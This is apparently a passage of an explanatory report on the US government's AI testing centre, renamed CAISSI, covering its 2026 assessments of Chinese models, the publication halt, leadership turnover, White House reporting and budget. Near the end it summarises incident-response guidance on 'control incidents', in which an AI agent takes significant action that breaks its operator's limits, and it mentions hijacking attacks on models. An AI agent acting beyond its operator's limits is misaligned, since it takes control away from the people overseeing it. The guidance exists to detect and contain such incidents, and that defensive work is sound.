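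NIST updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August but did not list the changes there. The page's main scores match those in The Decoder's earlier article, so the update does not seem to have altered the results.

### What happened to the tests for Chinese propaganda?

Neither July assessment contains a test for Chinese Communist Party narratives or censorship. CAISI had included such tests in its September 2025 report on DeepSeek and its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking. In the GLM-5.2 report, NIST defined the scope as capabilities, security and safeguards, and did not explain the omission.

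A likely reason for the lack of political tests is that CAISI's priorities changed after Mythos appeared in April. All three assessments since then include hacking, and the one of Kimi K3 covers nothing else. The GLM-5.2 report also omits the cost comparison that CAISI had made for DeepSeek's models. The June directive probably did not cause the lack of political tests, because the May report on V4 Pro had none either. CAISI also had the means to run them, since it had a larger set of political questions by December 2025.

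No official has confirmed this explanation, and there is no public answer to Representative Khanna's question about such tests. The centre has not formally dropped the subject. In late November, its home page at NIST still listed assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems as part of its mission.

Remler wrote in August that CAISI had found Chinese models' alignment with the party "deepening with every new Chinese model". The public reports don't support a claim that broad, because only two of them measured this alignment and their scores are not comparable. Remler may have been relying on unpublished results. If CAISI has such results, withholding them seems inconsistent with the AI Action Plan.

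### Has CAISI published anything since July?

NIST's list of CAISI's publications includes an item on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It opens much like the GLM-5.2 assessment and is probably a third assessment of a Chinese model. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. The company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The item on NIST's list mentions the release of the weights, so NIST must have posted it in late August or later.

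The later items on the list are guidance.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 | Chinese model |
| Late August or later | Item on GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
| After the change of name to CAISSI | Key practices for incident readiness and response | Guidance for training and testing models |
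| By early December | Draft on evaluating "SI-driven uplift", open for comment until 22 February 2027 | Guidance for measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities |

"SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST also continued to publish on testing methods. On 7 August it released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and invited comments until 6 October.

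The list includes no assessment of an American model since the one of o1 in December 2024. The list is incomplete, since it also lacks the May announcement of the company agreements, which CAISI had taken down. But a new government report on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic would have attracted a lot of attention, and neither Khanna in August nor the Associated Press in November mentioned one. UK AISI published results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September.

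CAISI continued to publish scores for American models when it used them for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report includes nine scores for Mythos Preview. The text of the Kimi K3 assessment gives only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without naming them. The omission of names might reflect a new caution about American results, but UK AISI had also left models unnamed in some of its earlier work.

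### Why did the AP report that publication had stopped?

The two July assessments are on NIST's website, so the AP's statement in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is wrong if it means that nothing came out after June.

Further down, the AP story, as carried by ABC News, uses narrower wording and describes Congress asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. If those systems were American, this version may well be right, though the centre had released few reports on American systems before then.

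The AP may also have meant that the centre had published nothing recently. The GLM-5.3 item may be from as early as late August, and the two guidance documents may have come out after the AP's 8 November story. In late November, the news section of the centre's NIST home page still showed the July assessment of GLM-5.2. A reporter who looked there could easily have concluded that publication had stopped.

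### How far did the directive reach?

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2 less than six weeks after the Journal's article and before the 1 August deadline for the new testing system. This does not fit a complete and lasting ban on model assessments. If the pause was supposed to last until the executive order had been carried out, officials either exempted this assessment or ended the pause early.

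CAISI's reports on Chinese models also continued without obvious interruption. They were published on 30 September and 12 December 2025, and on 1 May and 17 July 2026. The longest gap, 140 days, came before the directive. The gap that included the directive was 77 days, about the same as the first. GLM-5.2 was not released publicly until a week after the Journal's article, so CAISI could not have had a report on it ready in early June. CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, for comparison and did not publish a separate report on it, but nobody has reported that officials blocked one.

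The simplest explanation is that the directive covered only American models. This would explain the steady flow of reports on Chinese models without assuming a later change of policy. But the lack of reports on American models is weak evidence for it, because CAISI had gone almost eighteen months without publishing one before the directive. The accounts from June also don't mention an exemption for Chinese models, and Senator Budd evidently believed that the halt covered them.

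Officials could instead have stopped all publication of evaluations in June and then relaxed the ban for Chinese models. This fits the broad wording of the June accounts better, and it would explain why nobody described an exemption at the time. Officials had good reasons to do so, since powerful Chinese models were arriving quickly and the Action Plan had called for some public reports on them. But they would have had to relax the ban within about five weeks, and no official or news report has described such a change.

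Case-by-case approval by the White House is also possible. The GLM-5.2 assessment was released nine days after it was completed, which left time for a review, though ordinary checks inside NIST could also have taken that long. The report gives Z.ai's stock-market value ($65 billion) as of 17 July, the last of those days, so somebody was still editing it then. The Kimi K3 assessment came out very quickly for a report that two governments had to agree on, which suggests that officials wanted it published, or at least did not delay it. Neither report shows who gave permission.

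Politics may have influenced which evaluations were published. The Kimi K3 result showed American models far ahead in the same month that Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying one of them. Lutnick had used the September 2025 DeepSeek results to promote American AI, and officials could use the Kimi K3 result the same way. Publishing evaluations only of foreign models also spares American companies from embarrassing findings.

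The contents of the GLM-5.2 report don't fit that theory very well. CAISI reported that the Chinese model resisted every public hijacking attack and was only about four months behind the American frontier in hacking ability. An official choosing results to make China look bad would have done better to include the propaganda tests, which CAISI left out. If there was political selection, it probably affected which countries' models CAISI could report on more than what it could say about them.

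The record therefore suggests that, by mid-July at the latest, the halt applied only to reports on American models. It does not show whether reports on Chinese models were exempt from the start, received a general exemption later, or needed permission each time.

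## What has become of CAISI since June 2026?

CAISI survived the June 2026 directive, which had looked like a threat to its future, and was still part of NIST in late November. It has a new name and has had no permanent director since July. In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

### Why did Chris Fall leave?

The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Fall had resigned, about three months after it picked him in place of Collin Burns. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department did not explain the circumstances.

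A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. There is some support for this, since Raman was sworn in on 30 June and so must have started looking almost as soon as he arrived. Fall was also easy to appoint at short notice because he was already working at the department, as an adviser to the deputy secretary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

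But the department is not known to have called the job temporary in April, and a caretaker would normally stay until a successor was ready. Fall left before the department had announced a successor. The official explanation may be true without explaining why he left when he did.

No source connects his resignation with the June directive, though he resigned six weeks after the Wall Street Journal's story. CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models through the change of leader. Its GLM-5.2 assessment came out three days before the department confirmed his departure, and its Kimi K3 assessment three days after.

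Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became CAISI's acting director while continuing to run NIST. NIST also has laboratories for communications, materials, physics and other fields, so he can give CAISI only part of his attention. The arrangement also removes a layer of management, leaving CAISI without a separate director who could take its side in an argument with NIST's leadership.

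In July the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. The post was still empty when the AP wrote about the centre on 8 November, and no permanent director is known to have been appointed by early December. By then the vacancy had lasted longer than Fall's time in the job. The job is probably hard to fill because the last two people chosen for it lasted a few days and three months, and candidates might reasonably wonder who would really be in charge.

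### Why is it now called CAISSI?

The new name results from an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September, the date on the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that Trump had tried out the idea at the United Nations a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then held a poll on Truth Social, his social media site, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" and the rest to "superior intelligence".

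The change can easily mislead readers of government documents. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far better than people at almost everything. The order applies its term to everything that US law already defines as AI, which may include a simple spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress, so it was due in late November.

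There does not seem to have been a separate announcement about the unit. NIST edited its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, the day after Trump signed the order. The unit was using its new name by 16 October, when it published guidance as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so the longer name was a deliberate choice. CAISSI is the unit's third name in about three years, and a House bill would give it a fourth.

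Renaming the centre seems to have changed little else. Its home page at NIST lists largely the same functions that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order exempted existing contracts, so the centre probably did not have to rewrite its agreements with AI companies.

### What is the Super Intelligence Force?

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October, five days after signing the order on terminology. The force is to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. According to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*, it will also handle the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure.

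Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. Trump said they would report to him and to Susie Wiles, who was still chief of staff. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that the force would also include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

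None of these six comes from the Commerce Department, and CAISSI has no publicly known role in the force. In late November the centre's list of functions included working with the intelligence agencies and the White House science office, but nothing about the force. The two bodies' jobs may overlap, because CAISSI is supposed to be the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and the force coordinates the government's relations with the same companies.

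Clayton's position makes the force look like a partial win for those who wanted the intelligence agencies in charge. Cairncross's office wanted to put a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. That centre is not known to exist, but the director now leads the coordination of AI policy.

The force could still help CAISI, even without giving it a seat. Kupor's agency oversees federal hiring, and CAISI has trouble competing with private companies for AI experts. It would benefit if Kupor made it easier to hire them quickly or pay them more.

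Nobody has publicly been given the job of monitoring the voluntary AI accord that Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on the same day as the terminology order. ABC News, in an AP story it carried in November, reported that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" but that his administration had not said how it would monitor them. CAISSI would be an obvious choice because it has testing agreements with four of the six companies (Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI), but it would probably need more staff to do the job well.

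### Are its staff reporting to the White House?

The AP reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the AP did not name. Its sources were two former government officials who knew about the discussions and spoke anonymously to protect the people still working at the centre. The discussions were still going on at the time, so the arrangement may have changed since.

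In October, The Information reported a plan to move the centre's leaders to the White House. That makes the account more believable, though the two reports describe slightly different things. An informal reporting line may have been a first step toward the move, or a milder substitute for it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

The arrangement may also be older than it sounds. If Lutnick did invite Cairncross and Kratsios in April to help manage CAISI, as a Commerce official claimed, the White House had already been involved in running it for about six months. If the office in the AP story is Cairncross's, his departure means the staff would now be dealing with someone else.

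Critics told the AP they worried that politics might influence decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. They feared that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped the government would rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts.

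The centre has never had much legal independence, although the AP called it "an independent division" of Commerce. The president could always have put pressure on it through Lutnick, so the new arrangement would mainly bypass the people in between. Raman could object on scientific grounds to an instruction to soften a report, but he might never hear about one that went straight to his staff. Informal instructions may also leave no document for Congress or a court to demand, as seems to have happened with the June directive.

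There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, and CAISI could apparently still report unwelcome results on GLM-5.2 in July. But that was months before the AP described the new arrangement, and outsiders could not detect a change to an unpublished report on an American model.

Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible. Johnson wrote in July that the White House had made CAISI's work one of its main ways of judging whether a new model was a big advance in cyber or other abilities. If so, officials wanted the centre's results even though they had restricted what it could publish, and the centre already had some influence at the White House before the reported change.

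The argument about money is weaker, because Congress sets the budget. Kratsios had already told a House committee in July that CAISI could use more resources, and he could do that without its staff reporting to the White House. The House bill would give the centre a formal role in White House policy meetings, which could bring it the same prominence and leave a clearer record of who asked for what.

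### How much money and staff does it have?

CAISI gets $10 million a year. The AP put UK AISI's budget at about eight times that amount, while Transformer estimated in July that it was almost six times. The two may have used different budget years or exchange rates, but on either estimate the British government spends far more on this work than the American government, although most of the leading AI companies are American.

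If each specialist costs $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, CAISI's entire $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for renting the computers that run the models. CAISI can borrow experts from other agencies, as it did for the o1 tests, but those agencies have their own priorities.

The AP also reported departures from the centre without saying how many people had left. Losing even a few could matter, because a small team may have only one or two people who know how to run a particular test. Nobody has publicly linked these departures to the halt on publication. Higher pay in the private sector is at least as likely a reason, and some researchers may also have left for jobs where they could publish.

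### Which parts of its work continue?

The standards work is faring best. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives companies voluntary advice on AI agents that do things nobody told them to do. The guidance calls such an event a "control incident" if the agent takes significant action that breaks its operator's limits. A hijacked agent does not count, because the attacker instructed it.

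The guidance's ten practices cover preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. For example, a company should check and strengthen the agent's containment before letting the agent resume work. The last two are to notify the government and to share information publicly. The advice is sensible, but the centre giving it has not published an assessment of an American model since 2024.

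The NSA helped write the guidance, the kind of cooperation Senator Budd had wanted, but has not taken over the civilian work on standards.

On 24 November, CAISI released a draft on measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities, and it is taking comments until February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating AI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This measurement matters particularly for biological weapons, where a model's score on a set of questions does not show how much it would help a novice in a laboratory.

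CAISI kept testing American models internally after the directive, at least for a while. According to Mitchell, Anthropic said around the time Commerce lifted its export controls that CAISI's researchers had tested both the company's earlier safeguards and its new ones, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The earlier safeguards were presumably the ones on Fable 5 when Commerce restricted it. Only Anthropic's account of the findings is public, but if it is accurate, CAISI thought highly of safeguards that another part of the Commerce Department had treated as inadequate.

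No test of a particular American model since June is publicly known, apart from the comparison runs in the July assessments. Testing may have continued, since the centre rarely announced such tests before June. The federal government also has uses for unpublished results. According to NIST, CAISI had agreed before the directive to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, evaluate AI models during procurement.

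The company agreements are probably still in force, though the government has said little about them since CAISI took down its announcement in May. In late November the centre still listed voluntary agreements with developers among its functions, and no company is known to have withdrawn. But the companies agreed to work with technical staff at NIST. A company that distrusts the White House might hesitate to give unreleased models to staff who report to it, and would be free to stop providing them.
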